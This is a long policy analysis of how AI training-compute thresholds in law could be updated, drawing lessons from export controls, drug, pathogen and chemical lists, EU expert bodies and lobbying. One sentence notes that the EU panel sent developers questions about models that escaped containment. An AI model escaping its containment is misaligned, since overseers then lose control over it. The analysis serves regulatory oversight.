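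California's consumer privacy law instead ties its monetary thresholds to consumer prices. On 1 January of every odd-numbered year, the state's privacy agency must raise them to reflect any increase in the state's consumer price index. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, specifies the index, the months to compare and the rounding, and gives the agency until 15 January to post the results. The first adjustment raised the revenue test from $25 million to $26.625 million, according to Orrick's *California Privacy Protection Agency increases fines and penalties for 2025* (2024).

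The legislature exempted these adjustments from the state's normal rulemaking procedure, which makes sense because the agency has nothing to decide. Trade groups objected to giving the Attorney General unchecked authority over SB 53's definitions, but that objection would hardly apply to a formula like this.

The EU's Digital Services Act combines a formula with a delegated act. Its heaviest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. If the population rises or falls by at least 5%, the Commission must adopt a delegated act that resets the threshold to a tenth of the population, rounded to the nearest million. The legislature chose the fraction and the trigger, so the Commission only does the arithmetic. The population was about 447 million in 2020 and has grown by less than 1% since, so the threshold hasn't changed.

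| Threshold | What it follows | Who publishes the index | Recent movement of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| US merger filings | Gross national product | US Bureau of Economic Analysis | About 5.9% in a year |
| California privacy law | Consumer prices in California | California Department of Industrial Relations | About 6.5% over two years |
| EU Digital Services Act | EU population | Eurostat, the EU's statistical office | Less than 1% since 2020 |
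| A relative AI threshold | The largest training run | No public body | About 400% a year at fivefold growth |

### The missing index

The first three formulas in the table work because a public office publishes the index, and no company can noticeably change a country's output, prices or population. A single company can determine the size of the largest training run, and it doesn't have to tell anyone.

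Outside estimates are a poor substitute. Epoch AI's two figures for GPT-4.5 differ by a factor of six, so if that model's training run were the largest known, T would be just as uncertain. Epoch's list of models above 10^25 stops at mid-2025, so it has no figures for leading closed 2026 models such as GPT-6 Astra. Other researchers may have published estimates for some of these models, but no government has adopted any as an official figure.

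The Commission is probably best placed to create an index, because providers already report their compute totals to it. It could publish the largest notified total every quarter without naming the company, though competitors might guess which one it is. The figure would leave out models not offered in the EU and would depend on developers' own reports.

Verification would also have to change. Most of the checks that Erben and colleagues propose are meant to catch developers that underreport their compute, since that is how they gain under a fixed threshold. Under a relative threshold, the leading developer could gain by overreporting, because a higher C might free its older models from the law. At the chip prices assumed earlier, a genuine run of 2 × 10^27 operations would cost about $2.8 billion, but a developer could falsely report one at no cost.

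The study recommends requiring two estimates, one from the hardware and one from the model's size and training data. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and the study suggests treating a gap of more than tenfold as implausible. A developer that tripled one of its figures might therefore pass. Records from cloud companies would be better evidence, but about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and the EU's legal authority to demand such records is unclear.

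### Reviews on a calendar

A scheduled review needs less precise data than a formula, because officials can weigh conflicting estimates before they choose a number. But the interval between reviews matters. If the largest training run grows fivefold each year, it will grow by a factor of about 2.2 between the twice-yearly reviews that Erben and colleagues recommend, 5 between the yearly reports in California, and 25 between the reviews in the federal FRONTIER Act.

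Officials can allow for some of this in advance. The study advises that a threshold meant to last six months should anticipate a doubling of training compute. It also suggests that regulators publish a non-binding range for future thresholds, based on recent growth, so that developers planning a training run of two to six months know roughly what to expect. An emergency procedure could deal with a sudden breakthrough between reviews, and a minimum period between changes could protect developers from constant adjustments.

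A legislature could go further and make the projected increases binding, for example by doubling the threshold every six months. Developers would know each future threshold years in advance, and nobody could manipulate it. New York's original cost test had a somewhat similar effect, since a fixed sum buys more compute as chips improve, but by the study's estimate that improvement is only about 1.35× a year.

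Training runs may grow faster or slower than the schedule assumes. Suppose the threshold starts at 10^26 and doubles every six months, while the largest run starts at 10^27 and doubles only every year. After four years the threshold would be 2.6 × 10^28 and the largest run 1.6 × 10^28, so the law would cover nobody. A legislature could prevent this by letting the regulator cancel an increase, or by stopping increases automatically whenever fewer than ten models remain above the threshold. An automatic stop would need only a reliable count of models near the threshold, which is easier to obtain than the exact size of the largest run.

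## Computer export limits and regulated lists in other fields

US officials spent the 1990s raising a computing threshold that kept going out of date. Exporters needed a licence to sell fast computers to certain countries, because a buyer could use the same machine to forecast the weather or to help design a nuclear weapon. The threshold was a speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), rather than a total like training compute, but it went out of date for much the same reason. Regulators of drugs, pathogens and chemicals instead keep lists of named substances, and they have had decades to learn how to add entries quickly, deal with near copies and remove entries.

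### How the computer threshold moved

According to McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), the Commerce Department required a licence to export computers above 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) in 1992 and above 1,500 in 1994. In 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Most of the later argument was about Tier 3, a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. Exporters needed a licence to sell these countries computers above a set threshold. In 1997 Congress added a lower threshold, above which exporters had to notify the government before selling.

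| Change | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Notification needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | No such rule until the 1997 law set 2,000 |
| August 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers | 6,500 from January 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers | 12,500 from August 2000 |
| October 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | 28,000 from February 2001 |
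| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 from March 2001 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted seven revisions to the computer export limit between 1993 and January 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) puts the total increase at nearly a thousandfold over eight years, or about 2.4× a year. The largest AI training runs have been growing about twice as fast.

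In July 1999 the Clinton administration committed to reviewing the policy every six months, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000). This commitment was part of the reason the limits changed so rapidly after 1999. No statute required the reviews, but three more increases followed in the next eighteen months. Computer makers were pressing for each increase, and their pressure probably mattered more than the review schedule.

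### Waiting for Congress

The notification rule came from the National Defense Authorization Act for 1998, which became law in November 1997. Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604* reproduces the text as later amended. An exporter had to tell the Commerce Department about any planned sale above the notification threshold to a Tier 3 country. Five agencies, including the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, then had ten days to object. If any one of them objected in writing, the exporter needed a licence.

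The president could change the notification threshold, but first had to send Congress a report on whether other countries were selling computers of the speeds in question, all the potential military uses of computers at the new level, and the effect of those uses on national security. The new threshold originally took effect 180 days after the report, which gave Congress time to pass a law against it, though the change didn't need Congress's approval.

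The wait did not apply to the licence threshold, so the two thresholds rose at different times. The licence threshold rose to 28,000 MTOPS on 13 October 2000, but the notification threshold stayed at 12,500 until 26 February 2001. A manufacturer selling a 20,000 MTOPS computer to a Chinese university in November 2000 would have needed no licence, but would still have had to notify the department and wait to see whether any agency objected.

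Industry complained that the six-month wait was far too long for products that changed every few months. In 1999 a late adjustment and the wait had together kept Apple and IBM from selling some single-processor personal computers in certain markets. In May 2000 the House voted 415 to 8 to cut the wait to 60 days (Odessey, *House Passes Provision to Cut Computer Export Review to 60 Days*, 2000). The Senate agreed in July, 86 to 11, although the administration had asked for 30 days (Disarmament Diplomacy, *Senate Relaxes Computer Export Regulations*, 2000). The change became law that October. President Clinton first used the shorter period on 19 January 2001, and the new level took effect on 20 March (Commerce Department, *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006*, 2006).

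But Congress was not ready to drop the wait altogether. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the 1998 act's computer rules. The FRONTIER Act, the federal AI bill, has a 180-day delay, the same length that Congress found too long for computers in 2000.

The act also made its limits harder to loosen than to tighten. The president could add a country to the list at once, but removing one took 120 days, and some countries could not be removed at all. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, allows only loosening, because its threshold can only be raised.

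### What the auditors found

GAO reviewed the president's justifications and repeatedly found them inadequate. The worst was probably the one for the increase from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. The president's report to Congress argued that restricting machines of that speed was pointless because ten companies would be selling computers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors by early 2002. When GAO asked the ten companies, only one was making such a computer, and some had no plans to make one. The prediction had come from industry, and Commerce officials told GAO that they had done no formal study of foreign availability because industry had made its case informally.

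The report also contained little about military uses, although computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the Defense Department's own military computing needs. Defense officials said they had chosen the level based on the market and what the government could realistically control, not on what an adversary could do with the machines.

The Commerce Department replied that its review had been thorough. The State Department conceded some gaps but thought they didn't matter much, because a buyer could get the same power by linking many small computers. GAO had made a similar point two years earlier in *Export Controls* (2000), which describes clusters of ordinary components that reached about 70,000 MTOPS when the licence threshold was 28,000, and calls the system of controlling individual machines ineffective. But GAO also noted that clusters were harder to run than to build, so a single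 fast computer still had some value to a foreign weapons laboratory.

Both sides seem to have been right, since the increases were badly argued and the old thresholds were failing. Wide availability is a good reason to stop restricting an export, but a poor reason for an AI regulator to stop asking a developer for safety tests, because the model is no less dangerous than before. The short-lived 2025 rule on exports of model weights exempted closed models weaker than the best open ones because stronger models were already widely available.

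### Changing the measure took ten years

A study for the Commerce and Defense Departments concluded in November 1995 that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls. The government kept using it until April 2006 and raised the threshold six times in those years.

The problem was what the formula counted. It gave credit for short, simple operations that cheap chips had begun doing for video and sound, which overstated their usefulness for science by up to a factor of two. It also treated a cluster of ordinary processors much like a vector supercomputer, a specialised machine that performs one operation on many numbers at once and was more valuable for military research. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced it with "adjusted peak performance":

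adjusted peak performance = 0.9 × speed of vector processors + 0.3 × speed of other processors

The speeds are in trillions of high-precision floating-point operations per second, and the result is in weighted teraflops. The new licence threshold was 0.75. A vector machine reached it at about 0.83 trillion operations per second and an ordinary cluster at 2.5 trillion, so the threshold was three times as strict for vector machines, the more sensitive kind. An AI law could weight compute similarly, for example by counting reinforcement learning more heavily than pre-training, if regulators had good evidence of how much each contributes to dangerous abilities.

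The switch from MTOPS had needed agreement among the 40 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls. The United States had earlier raised its own threshold to 190,000 MTOPS without the group, while the other members stayed at 28,000. In 2002 the Secretary of Commerce told GAO that replacing MTOPS would require changing the statute, which named that measure. In 2006 the administration replaced it anyway, with a presidential report and a new regulation. Exporters had little reason to sue, because the change mostly freed them from controls. Companies would be much more likely to sue over a new measure that added to their duties.

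GAO was still not satisfied, and its *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found no record of why officials had picked 0.75 over the other levels they considered. Since 2002 the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers with strict conditions on their use, and under the new threshold 28 of them would have needed no licence. The Defense Department answered that listing every military use was impractical because computing changed so fast. If so, the administration could have asked Congress to change the requirement, but GAO pointed out that the president's report mentioned no such request.

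### Listing a drug

The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules, as the U.S. Code's *Schedules of controlled substances* (2009) sets out, with the tightest controls in Schedule I. The U.S. Code's *Authority to Control; Standards and Schedules* (2018) gives the power to add drugs to the Attorney General, who has passed the job to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). An ordinary listing has four steps:

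1. The DEA or the health department starts the process, or any interested person petitions for it.
2. The health department evaluates the drug's effects, pattern of abuse, risk to public health and other factors. If it recommends no controls, the DEA can't impose any.
3. The DEA proposes a rule, and anyone affected can ask for a hearing.
4. The DEA issues a final rule that puts the drug in a schedule.

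The process for changing US drug controls has no general deadline and can take more than a decade. A doctor petitioned the DEA in 1999 to tighten controls on painkillers that combine hydrocodone with other drugs, and the new rule took effect in October 2014.

In 1984, Congress added a faster way to list new street drugs. If the DEA finds an "imminent hazard to the public safety", it can put a substance in Schedule I 30 days after giving notice. It must consider the history, extent and significance of the abuse and the risk to public health, according to Drug Policy Facts, but the health department can't veto the order. FindLaw's *Temporary scheduling* (2025) says the order lapses after two years, or three if a permanent listing is under way. According to a note reproduced by CustomsMobile, the limits were one year and eighteen months until Congress lengthened them in 2012, evidently because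 the DEA needed more time than Congress had first expected.

In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court read the law as letting a defendant challenge one of these temporary orders in a criminal case, although a summary by PolicyRisk states that courts can't review them. The Court also held that the imminent-hazard test gave the Attorney General enough guidance to satisfy the Constitution, which suggests that Congress could write a similar emergency power for AI.

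Chemists can get around a list of controlled drugs by slightly altering a molecule, so Congress passed a law in 1986 to cover these analogues. It lets prosecutors treat an unlisted substance as a Schedule I drug if its structure is substantially similar to that of a Schedule I or II drug, it has a similar or stronger effect (or the seller claims it does), and the seller intends people to consume it. Experts often disagree in court about what counts as substantially similar. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must also show the defendant knew the substance was a controlled drug or an analogue, or knew the features that made it an analogue.

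### Listing a pathogen

The US select agent list names viruses, bacteria and toxins that could pose a severe threat. A laboratory that holds one must register, secure it and put its staff through government background checks. The health department lists threats to people, the agriculture department lists threats to animals and plants, and they share responsibility for those that threaten both.

For human pathogens, the health secretary has to consider how badly exposure affects people, how contagious the agent is, and whether treatments and vaccines exist. The departments consult scientific experts inside and outside government, propose changes, take public comments and publish a final rule. They must review the list at least every two years.

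In practice, a round of changes can take much longer. The departments asked for early comments on one review in March 2020, proposed changes in January 2024, and removed several agents, including three species of *Brucella* bacteria, in January 2025. Researchers had long complained that listing these bacteria held back work on a vaccine for cattle and wildlife.

Additions can be quicker. In November 2021 the health department listed laboratory-made hybrids of the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19, with immediate effect, and took comments afterwards. Unlike a temporary drug order, this listing had no end date.

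The rules also cover genetically modified versions of listed agents. A laboratory can request an exclusion for a weakened strain, and the government has granted many. But if an alteration restores an excluded strain's virulence, the rules cover the altered version.

### Listing a hazardous chemical

The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, has a "candidate list" of substances of very high concern. These include chemicals that cause cancer or damage fertility and chemicals that build up in the environment without breaking down. Companies that sell products containing more than 0.1% of a listed substance must tell their business customers, and any consumers who ask.

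1. A member state, or the European Chemicals Agency at the Commission's request, prepares a file on the substance.
2. The agency publishes the proposal and invites comments, usually for 45 days.
3. If nobody sends comments, the agency adds the substance to the list.
4. If there are comments, a committee of member states decides, but only if it is unanimous.
5. If the committee can't agree, the Commission prepares a decision and member states vote on it.

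The agency normally updates the list twice a year, and an uncontroversial substance takes about five months to go from published proposal to listing. The steps have short deadlines. If no one responds to a proposal, the substance is listed, whereas California's AI threshold would stay unchanged.

Regulators also choose from the candidate list when adding to a stricter list of substances that companies can't use after a set date without permission. An AI law could copy this with a first list that imposed only disclosure duties. Regulators might then be more willing to act on early evidence, because a mistake would burden the developer less.

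### Emergency listing that expires

A measure like a temporary drug order would suit Wren, the hypothetical model that helps with biological weapons. The law could let a regulator list a named model for six months, whatever its training compute, if tests showed an imminent risk of catastrophic harm. The listing would lapse unless the regulator proposed a permanent rule within that time. This would be much more precise than an emergency cut in the threshold.

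The European Commission's existing power to designate models is narrower, because a model has to match the most advanced ones. Its designations don't expire.

Six months is a better limit for an order on AI than the two years allowed for drugs. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed to train a model with Wren's abilities would fall from 4 × 10^24 operations to about 1.1 × 10^23 by the end of a two-year order, and the regulator would probably face many such models by then.

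But an expiry date doesn't guarantee a decision. In February 2018 the DEA put all unlisted substances closely related to fentanyl, the synthetic opioid, in Schedule I by temporary order. Congress extended the order in 2020 and several times after that, and made the listing permanent only in July 2025. The controls never lapsed because almost nobody in Congress wanted to be responsible for legalising new forms of fentanyl. A temporary listing of one AI model would be more likely to lapse, because it would have fewer defenders in Congress and at least one well-funded opponent, the model's developer.

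### Coverage of close variants

An analogue rule for AI might cover a model that a developer makes by distilling or modifying a covered model, if the new model has a similar dangerous ability. New York's first law had a clause much like this for distilled models, but it also included a cost test.

| Model | Derived from a covered model? | Similar dangerous ability? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wren, distilled from a frontier model | Yes | Yes | Covered |
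| A customer-service chatbot distilled from the same teacher | Yes | No | Not covered |
| A model as dangerous as Wren, trained without a teacher | No | Yes | Not covered |

The second row is the most important. A rule that simply added a teacher's compute to the student's total would cover the chatbot too. The fentanyl order has a similar fault because it defines the class by chemical structure alone, and critics objected that it would cover inactive substances and perhaps useful medicines.

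The third row shows a serious gap. The analogue rule also doesn't cover a new drug with an unfamiliar structure, but the DEA can then list the drug by name. An AI law with a variant rule would need a similar emergency power as a backup.

Proving the first condition would be harder than it is for drugs. A chemist can work out the structure of a seized powder, but nobody can reliably tell from a finished model which other model's output it was trained on. The regulator would need the developer's training records, or records from the company that made the other model showing who had sent it millions of questions. Some developers might not know that they had trained on another model's output, because the web now contains a great deal of AI-written text. A rule could deal with this as the Supreme Court did in *McFadden*, by covering only developers who knew where their training text came from.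 It could also set a minimum amount of text, so that a few chatbot answers in the training data didn't make a model a variant.

Regulators without a variant rule tend to list a substitute only after manufacturers have started using it. When the EU put bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics, on the candidate list in January 2017, manufacturers had already begun replacing it with a close relative, bisphenol S. The EU added bisphenol S in January 2023, six years later, which is about as long as the period from GPT-2 to GPT-5.

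### Scheduled review

The select agent list shows that a two-year review requirement can achieve little when agencies have no deadline for finishing. Officials update the candidate list faster, mainly because they decide on a few substances in each round and don't reopen the whole list.

A single compute threshold can't be broken into small pieces like this, but a review could still have a default outcome. For example, the regulator might propose a threshold every January that would take effect in June unless a named body objected. EU delegated acts already work this way once the Commission has adopted them. The US drug law is much weaker, since it requires officials to republish the schedules every year but not to reconsider their contents.

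### Removal from the list

Any interested person can petition the DEA to move a drug to a lower schedule or remove it from the schedules, and the DEA follows the same steps as when it lists a drug. The hypothetical Egret has no clear way out of the systemic-risk category in the EU's AI Act. A similar right to petition would help its provider if the regulator had to answer within a fixed time.

The exclusion for weakened pathogens is probably the most useful idea for AI in any of the three systems. A regulator could exempt Heron, the harmless writing assistant, on condition that the legal duties would apply again if further training gave it a dangerous ability. If Heron's developer had published the weights and another company did the training, that company would bear the duties, as a laboratory does when it restores a strain's virulence. Without this condition, a cautious regulator would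 have good reason to refuse most petitions for exemption.

The candidate list has no separate procedure for removal, and very few substances have left it. This does limited harm when a listed chemical causes cancer, because it will still cause cancer in twenty years. But a list of AI models that only grew would soon consist largely of models no longer in use.

### Where the comparison fails

Fentanyl is the same molecule whoever makes it, so one laboratory's findings about it apply everywhere. An AI developer, however, may change a model every few weeks under the same name, so a regulator who listed a model called "Wren" would have to decide whether the listing covered next month's version. A model's abilities also depend on the software around it, which is why GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on the same puzzle test. The EU can put a chemical on its candidate list because of the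 chemical's intrinsic properties, without estimating how many people will be exposed, but few of a model's dangerous properties are intrinsic in that sense.

Another difference is that people can copy a model. The DEA can seize pills after an emergency order, and a laboratory can destroy its samples. Listing a model after people have downloaded its weights puts duties on the developer but doesn't affect the copies they already have.

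Public comparisons between AI and medicine have usually been about approval before sale. In May 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told a US Senate subcommittee that AI systems should go through a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's before wide deployment. In a 2024 paper on such proposals, *An FDA for AI?*, Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell wrote that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier models badly, partly because the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, and many companies can be involved in making and using one system. They didn't reject the idea entirely, and expected better testing and experience with other AI rules to reduce some of the problems.

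Their first and third objections also apply to lists, but with less force. A drug approval system has to decide on every product before anyone can sell it, while a list needs a definition only for the few models that officials want to add. Wrongly listing a model for incident reporting would also do much less damage than wrongly refusing to let a company sell its product.

Rules based on use would avoid the problem of changing models, and the computer export controls included some rules of this kind. Licences often specified where a computer had to stay and what the buyer could do with it. By early 2002, American officials still had more than 700 checks on exported computers to carry out in China, where the government decided when they could visit. Policing the uses of a downloadable model would be harder, because those computers were large and kept at known addresses, while a regulator wouldn't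 know where copies of the model were.

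## Experts, evidence and industry influence

Officials need facts about current models to update a threshold by any method, and developers hold most of those facts. The European Union has gone further than California or South Korea in setting up expert bodies to reduce officials' dependence on developers, though the main body is only six months old.

### The Commission's advisers

The scientific panel is the body best placed to advise on the systemic-risk threshold. The European Commission appointed its 60 outside experts on 1 June 2026 for two years. They advise on which models belong in the systemic-risk category and how to test them, and the Commission lists compute measurement among their fields of expertise.

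*Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025) describes how member states pressed for national quotas on the panel. At least 48 of the 60 members must be nationals of an EU country, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and each of these countries should have one to three members if it has suitable applicants. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, doubted that every very small country could supply a specialist in advanced AI. He wanted people who had tested models independently and were used to scrutinising companies' claims. The final list includes some people with this background, such as Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the proposal to replace compute with a capability score.

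The Commission also hears from the AI Board, which represents the member states, and the Advisory Forum. The forum has 174 members from industry, universities and civil society, plus five permanent members, according to FRA (2026), the EU's fundamental rights agency. Neither body seems to have discussed the threshold recently. Uuk's account of their November meetings mentions AI literacy, market surveillance, AI companions and AI agents, but no review of the 10^25 figure.

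Before the panel existed, the Commission relied on a pool of outside experts that its Joint Research Centre ran from September 2024 to June 2025. The pool produced six studies, including the one that recommends raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. The Centre says this work informed the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, but it didn't release the studies until 14 October, almost three months after the guidelines. Companies and campaigners who commented on the proposed figures that spring therefore couldn't check the finished studies.

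### What an alert can do

The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel* reproduces both grounds.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure:

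1. Members prepare the alert, which they can do on their own initiative.
2. A majority of the whole panel, at least 31 of 60 members, votes to send it.
3. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act, counted from when it has all the information it needs.
4. If it acts, it first informs the AI Board. It can then ask the developer for documents, evaluate the model or request changes. If it doesn't act, it closes the alert.

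An alert can also lead the Commission to designate the model as having systemic risk, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. Alerts might help with the hypothetical Wren, which is dangerous in biology but mediocre at most other things. The first ground doesn't require a model to match the most advanced ones, so an alert could at least get the Commission to question Wren's developer. Designating Wren would still be difficult, because designation does require a model to match the most advanced ones.

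An alert is about one model, so the panel can't use it to change the threshold. But several alerts about models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP would be good evidence that the threshold was missing dangerous models. The panel can also give a general opinion on classification, which the Commission would normally have to publish.

The panel does not appear to have issued an alert or advised on the threshold by early December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that on 23 November members were still deciding the scope of their first tasks, on subjects such as evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control. They had already contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped containment. An alert could have stayed confidential, but the panel is unlikely to have finished studying the threshold so early in its work.

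The delay has already left a gap in enforcement. In the summer of 2025, MLex reported that the Commission was counting on alerts to prompt investigations from that August, before it could fine anyone. The Commission then took another ten months to appoint the people who could issue those alerts.

The panel also depends on the office it advises. The Commission appoints the chair, on the panel's recommendation, and chooses the member who leads each task. It pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so they would not be paid for writing an opinion on the threshold on their own initiative.

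### A small office

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in mid-2026, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a headline figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models, perhaps because it counts a different group.

GovAI's median forecast is that 77 models will be above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, and 24 above 10^26. With 40 people, the safety unit would have about two models per person under the present threshold of 10^25 and fewer than one under a threshold of 10^26. This is only a rough guide, because some of those models aren't on sale in Europe and many are old, but it supports the argument that a higher threshold would let officials study each model more closely.

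The Commission could also hire more people, but hiring has been slow. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in autumn 2025 that the office was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn seven figures. The office could hire only EU citizens, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute, which had about 250 staff at the time, accepts most nationalities for technical jobs. Applications to be the AI Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the Commission announced the appointment in July 2026, according to The Brussels Times.

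Pour Demain, a civil society group, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* That is about four times the size of the present safety unit. The EU AI Office has hired independent researchers for oversight, including specialists from METR, according to 24 Chasa's *Страхове от AI разтърсиха Силициевата долина, Европа обаче остава спокойна*, a Bulgarian report based on a Politico article.

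### What a court would ask for

A regulator has to show how it got from the evidence to its new threshold, but it doesn't have to prove that the threshold is the best possible one.

In the United States, a court can set aside an agency's rule if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The federal car safety regulator had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because it doubted that detachable belts would do much good. The Supreme Court rejected the decision, mainly because the regulator hadn't considered requiring airbags alone. An agency could lose in the same way if it raised an AI threshold to avoid covering too many harmless models but ignored an obvious alternative, such as keeping the threshold and exempting those models.

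Courts can uphold a rule even when the agency lacked data. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the US Supreme Court let the Federal Communications Commission relax its limits on media ownership, although the agency had little evidence of how this would affect ownership by women and minorities. The agency had asked the public for data and made a reasonable judgement based on what it received. The Court held that agencies generally don't have to do their own studies. Export controls are largely exempt from this kind of review, which helps explain why congressional auditors, rather than judges, criticised the weak evidence for raising the computer limits around 2000.

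EU courts look for a "manifest error" when they review the Commission's complex technical judgements. Judges must still check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support the conclusion, as the Court of Justice said in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a dispute over import duty on an electron microscope, the Court struck down a Commission decision partly because the Commission had consulted experts who lacked the necessary technical knowledge.

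The most relevant case for the scientific panel is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). The Council had banned an antibiotic in animal feed, although a scientific committee had found no immediate risk to health. The court upheld the ban but ruled that an institution that rejects its experts' opinion must explain why, with reasoning at least as scientific as theirs. The panel has not yet given an opinion on raising the threshold to 10^26. If it advised against the change, the Commission could still make it, but would have to answer the panel's arguments in detail.

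Raising a threshold would probably face less scrutiny in court than lowering one, because the companies it releases from duties have no reason to sue.

### The evidence for raising the threshold to 10^26

If the Commission wanted to raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 and defend the decision properly, it would need at least the following evidence.

| Evidence | Who has it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
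| Which models fall between the two thresholds | Providers, and the Commission from their notifications | A public list. Epoch AI has 31 such models, but its list stops at mid-2025 |
| How accurate the compute totals are | Developers and cloud companies | An agreed way to measure compute, and checks on what developers report |
| Whether any of these models is dangerous | Developers and outside testers | Results from the same tests on all of them |
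| Whether future models of this size will be dangerous | Developers, who know how fast their own methods are improving | Agreement among outside researchers, whose estimates run from about 3× to 60× a year |
| What the duties cost, and what risks they have uncovered | Providers and the AI Office | Published figures |
| How many models the AI Office can study well | The Commission | An estimate of the staff time each model takes |

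The Commission could fill the first gap fairly quickly, because the Act already requires it to publish a list of systemic-risk models. The third and fourth are harder to fill and matter more. The case for raising the threshold would be strong if none of the models in between could do serious harm. If two or three could, the Commission would want to designate them individually before releasing the rest.

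The Commission might have to go through the panel to get the missing test results. Its ordinary power to demand information is for checking whether a provider complies with its duties, as Mondaq explains, so a provider could object to questions meant only to help choose a new threshold. But the Commission can also request information that the panel needs for its own work, which includes advice on classification. The panel member leading the task would need the support of at least 20 of the 60 members and would have to show that the work was impossible without the information, and the AI Office could still refuse.

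Even then, only that member and up to two colleagues would see the answers, under confidentiality rules. The rest of the panel and the public would have to trust their summary. That protects trade secrets but makes the advice harder to check.

### A request in the German lobby register

Germany requires registered lobbyists to upload their important written submissions, so anyone can read *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a June 2025 response to the Commission's consultation on its guidelines. It has no named author, but most of its requests would reduce the duties of companies that develop or sell access to large models.

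| Request | What happened |
|---|---|
| Raise the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26, ideally by August 2025 | It was still 10^25 in late 2026 |
| Let companies use a capability test as an alternative to the compute threshold | The Commission added no such alternative, though providers can use test scores to rebut the presumption |
| Stop counting the compute used to generate synthetic training text | The Commission kept counting it, unless the text is public |
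| Accept reasonable estimates of compute | The Commission accepts estimates that a provider honestly believes are within 30% |
| Stop adding a second company's training to the original total to see if a modified model passes 10^25 | The Commission used a separate one-third rule for modifications |

The final rules match the last two requests fairly closely, but that doesn't mean the submission caused them. Other companies probably asked for similar things, and some of the submission's arguments were good because they were about real problems, whoever benefits from fixing them. For example, adding the totals together could make a small company responsible for a systemic-risk model after a minor change to somebody else's model, and might even discourage companies from making small safety improvements to a model just below the threshold.

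The request for 10^26 has less support. The submission doesn't name any of the less capable models it wants excluded, and it gives no test results or costs. It also describes a model's training compute as "highly sensitive information", so outsiders would have trouble supplying the missing facts. Germany was also pressing for a higher threshold by July 2025, though no public evidence links this to the submission.

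The optional capability test could also be more lenient than it sounds. If a company could choose the test for each model, it would use the compute threshold for an efficient model with high scores and the capability test for a large model with low scores. The law would then cover only models above both thresholds. An efficient model such as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would stay below the compute threshold, so the optional capability test would not bring it under the law.

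Other groups want different things. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain organised the open letter of November 2026 that called for checks on developers' claims. The letter also called for the EU to use its full range of powers, up to fines and removing models from the market, but according to Uuk it didn't call for a new threshold. Open-source developers would gain the most from a higher threshold, because it would free them from the most duties. A small company that only fine-tunes other companies' models would probably care more about how the Commission counts modifications.

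The effect of lobbying is easier to trace in California, where the legislature's analysis links opponents' concerns to the removal of the Attorney General's power from SB 53. The Department of Technology must now consider input from outside groups, but it doesn't have to publish a response to each, so its first report may not show whose arguments the department accepted.

### Choosing what to reveal and when

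A developer can influence a threshold without lying. It can use strategic disclosure, which means choosing what to reveal, or when, so that officials set a rule more convenient for the developer.

Suppose a developer trains a model called Plover with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and notifies the Commission that it has passed the 10^25 threshold. The notification has to include test scores only if the developer wants to rebut the presumption. In January 2027, the Commission publishes a draft act that would raise the threshold to 10^26 in July. In February, the developer finds that Plover is one of the best models in the world at breaking into computer networks. If the developer publishes the test scores in March, officials may reconsider the draft. If it waits until August, Plover will be below the new threshold and the Commission will have to designate it by decision.

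Few companies would delay a leading model's release by five months just to influence a rule, because the delay would be very expensive, but holding back one set of test results costs almost nothing. Developers also have ordinary reasons to keep results about hacking private, so it is hard to prove that one withheld them to influence a rule.

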